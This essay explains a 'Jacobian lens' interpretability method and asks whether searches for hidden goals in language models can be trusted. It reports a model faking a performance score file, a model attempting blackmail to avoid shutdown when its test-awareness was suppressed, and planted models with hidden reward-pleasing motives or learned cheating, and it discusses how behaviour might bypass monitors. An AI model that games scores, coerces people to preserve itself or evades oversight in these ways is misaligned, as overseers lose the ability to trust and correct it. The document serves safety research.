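A probe requires someone to choose a concept in advance, but the Jacobian lens produces a list of words for any activation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), from Anthropic, introduced the lens to find representations that a model could put into words if asked. Shone and Dunlap used it to check the outputs of neurons.

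For each layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to the activation at one token would change the final layer's vectors at that token and all later ones. The Jacobian is the table of these rates of change. They average it over token positions and a thousand texts to get one matrix J for the layer. An activation h then gets a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

scores(h) = W · norm(J h)

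Here norm rescales the vector, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into scores for the next token. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that h tends to make the model produce, now or later.

The average separates general tendencies from effects that depend on context. Suppose moving the activation one unit along some direction raises the score for "spider" by 2 in each of four contexts. The average is 2, so the lens links that direction to "spider". If moving along another direction raises the score by 4 in two contexts and lowers it by 4 in the other two, the average is 0, and the lens would miss the link to "spider" even though the effect in each context is twice as large.

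Each token gets its own direction at each layer. The J-space consists of the activations made by adding up a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations.

This small part strongly influences what the model can report and work out. When the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" partway through the layers, and the model answered 8. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", it answered 6. They also split the model's concept vectors into a part inside the J-space, with about 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, and a part outside it. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, while they swapped one concept for another. Swapping the inside part put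 the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the outside part, scaled to the same size.

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-space directions at each token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. In the strongest version, accuracy on questions that need two steps of reasoning fell to nearly zero. The model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, answer multiple-choice questions, and find answers in a passage about as well as before. It did better on mathematics problems when it could write out its working, presumably because it had less to keep track of internally.

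These results weaken the case that one kind of goal could stay hidden. If a model has to work out a new harmful plan internally, some of the steps will probably pass through the J-space. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" while the model wrote the false values.

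The J-space can also carry the model's awareness of its situation. Gurnee's team gave Sonnet 4.5 a version of the test in which a model could blackmail someone who plans to shut it down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed directions for words such as "fake" and "simulation". The share of responses in which the model mentioned being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none.

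Nanda reviewed these results for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. He pointed out that removing a direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake", and a model that never writes that it is being tested may behave differently for that reason alone. He still expected the removal to have some effect beyond this, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail, even in runs where it did not mention a test.

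### Does frequent use make a goal visible?

Another reply to the original argument is that a goal that affects a wide range of behaviour must be in use much of the time, so it should leave a strong signal. Evidence from the auditing game's model, which had a hidden motive of pleasing reward models, gives this reply some support. Gurnee's team applied the lens at the start of the model's answers and found "reward" and "bias" among the top words on every kind of prompt, including "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden motive.

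Nanda was very impressed, because finding the motive had taken many researchers a while. But he was unsure how far the result would apply to ordinary models, since this kind of training can make a model represent its special subject all the time.

A second planted example suggests a further problem, because the lens's signal seems to reflect partly what the model had read about and partly what it had learned to do. The model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" on ordinary coding requests. The model was trained first on invented documents about cheating, then by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, and finally for safety. The words were already common after the documents, before the model had practised any cheating. They became more common after the coding tasks and less common after the safety training.

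An SAE can even miss a direction because the model uses it constantly. If a direction has strength 3 on every token, the SAE can include it in the constant b that it adds to every reconstruction, so no latent has to fire for it. This lowers the sparsity penalty and causes no reconstruction error. A researcher watching for active latents would not find such a direction, but could find it by comparing the model with an earlier version.

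The J-lens can miss well-practised skills for a different reason, which is that the model may perform them without using the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with fixed line lengths, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no character counts appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked the model for the count, numbers did appear, and changing them changed the answer. In a similar test, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model was reading a Spanish passage. The model then named Victor Hugo as a famous author in the passage's language, but when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish.

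A model could therefore pursue a goal through habits that leave little trace in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues say they are not comfortable claiming that monitoring the J-space is sufficient, partly because a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass it. However, other methods may still detect a signal outside the J-space. For example, researchers had already used a dictionary and probes to find the curve for character counts. Frequent use makes a goal more likely to be detectable by some method, but not by any particular one.

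The lens has other limitations. Barez and colleagues note that it works mainly with single tokens and best in a certain range of layers. Its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of Sonnet 4.5. It also lists words without showing how they relate, so a list with "grader", "deceive" and "user" would not show whether the model planned to deceive the grader or had noticed that the user was trying to.

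Nanda expects the lens to help investigators find possible explanations of strange behaviour, which they can then test in other ways. He does not expect it to flag everything important, and he predicts many false positives. He accepts that the effect exists, since his group replicated the main findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B.

### What is an empty search worth?

The value of finding nothing depends on how likely the search was to find a goal if there was one. Let p be the probability of a hidden goal before the search, and d the chance that the search finds a goal that exists. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability of a hidden goal after an empty search is

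p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose that p is 10 per cent. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have a hidden goal and 900 do not. A search that finds 15 per cent of hidden goals misses 85 of the 100, so it finds nothing in 985 models, 85 of which have a hidden goal.

| Chance of finding a goal | Goals missed | Empty searches | Probability of a goal after an empty search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent | 85 | 985 | 8.6 per cent |
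| 50 per cent | 50 | 950 | 5.3 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 20 | 920 | 2.2 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 5 | 905 | 0.6 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 1 | 901 | 0.1 per cent |

If a method finds hidden goals 95 per cent of the time when they exist, a search that finds nothing is strong evidence that there is no hidden goal. The same result hardly changes the probability of a hidden goal if the method finds them 15 per cent of the time, which is about the top rate for auditors with an NLA in the rerun of the auditing game.

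Repeating a weak search helps only if the attempts fail for different reasons. Ten independent searches that each find 15 per cent of goals would together find about 80 per cent. But if four fifths of goals are of a kind the method cannot detect, repeating it will never find more than 20 per cent.

False alarms make both results less informative. If the search finds 15 per cent of goals and wrongly reports a goal in 5 per cent of the models without one, the probability that a model has a goal is 9.0 per cent after an empty search. After an alarm it is only 25 per cent, because there would be 45 false alarms for every 15 real ones.

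The main difficulty is that nobody knows d for goals that arise in ordinary training. To measure it, researchers would need a set of models that they knew had such goals, including goals that current methods miss. If they used only the goals they had already discovered, they would overestimate the detection rate, because the sample would leave out every goal their methods had missed. They therefore plant goals in models and test how many they can find. But planted goals can be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the detection rate for natural goals could be higher or lower than the one measured.

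Even for planted goals, it takes many tests to establish a high detection rate. An auditor who finds all 20 planted goals in 20 tests might have a true detection rate of only 86 per cent, because at that rate 20 successes in a row would happen about one time in 20. Showing by the same standard that the rate is above 99 per cent would take about 300 successes in a row. The starting figure of 10 per cent is only an illustration, as there is no agreed way to estimate it.

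### How reliable could interpretability become?

In a 2025 post, Nanda explains why he no longer believes that interpretability is a realistic way to make highly reliable safeguards. Current tools miss things, and researchers have no independent record of a model's computation to check them against. He also thinks that models contain a long tail of half-learned rules and special cases. He guesses that deception belongs to the cleaner part of the model, but is not sure. Showing that a model has no mechanism for deception is especially hard, because researchers might always have overlooked one.

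Nanda expects neither interpretability nor testing a model from the outside to be highly reliable for AI far more capable than people. He recommends combining many imperfect methods. If their errors are different, each can catch some of what the others miss. He does not conclude that interpretability is useless or that testing from the outside is better.

One reader suggested that researchers who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could avoid having to prove a negative by running only that part, which would leave out anything hidden in the rest. Another replied that no explanation so far had covered more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of a model it was meant to explain. Nanda added that an SAE's reconstruction could carry hidden information in the exact strengths of its latents, or in latents whose labels are not quite accurate. Removing the reconstruction error would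 therefore not be enough to remove a hidden goal.

A third reader thought researchers would not need a complete list of a model's features, only to know whether deception was common and increasing from one generation of models to the next, or rare and decreasing. This is much easier to measure, and it would be useful if deception were widespread. It would not help with a goal that becomes active only in one rare situation.

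Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is more hopeful in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He hopes for something like a brain scan for AI, with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including tendencies to deceive or to seek power. He said he would bet strongly on achieving this within five to ten years. His main reason is the pace of progress. Researchers had gone from a few readable neurons to millions of features, and then to circuits that show steps in a model's reasoning. Some teams had also found a flaw that colleagues had planted in a model, with the help of interpretability tools.

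Amodei acknowledged that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, far more than any dictionary had found. He also worried that AI was advancing faster than the tools for understanding it. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but the auditors' results in 2026 suggest that it is still far from meeting that standard for hidden motives.

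Amodei and Nanda disagree less than they seem to, because they set different standards. Nanda suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. A tool that found 60 per cent of hidden goals would find "most" of them, but a search that found nothing would lower the probability of a hidden goal only from the starting figure of 10 per cent to 4.3 per cent. Such a tool would be a large improvement on current ones but would fall far short of Nanda's standard. They do disagree about how reliable the methods can become. Amodei expects steady improvement to produce a dependable test, whereas Nanda thinks the difficulty of proving a negative will remain, though he accepts that large numbers of AI researchers might find something new.

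*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), whose authors include Nanda and several Anthropic researchers, treats many of the obstacles as research problems that may have solutions. It argues that interpretability could give people more assurance about how AI systems will behave, but that its methods first need conceptual and practical improvements, including better ways to check whether an explanation is correct. This supports continued work on the methods, but the paper does not predict when anyone could rely on a search that finds no goal.

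Cammarata's work on neurons offers a different reason for optimism. An MLP's output is exactly the sum of what its neurons write, plus a constant, whereas a dictionary's reconstruction is approximate. If nearly every neuron has a function that people can understand, as he argues, auditors could in principle examine all of them without any reconstruction error. But in a model with a million neurons, each with a positive and a negative pole, they would still have to deal with 40,000 to 80,000 poles that fall in the 2 to 4 per cent he does not yet understand. Good labels for single neurons would also not reveal what 300 weak neurons do together.
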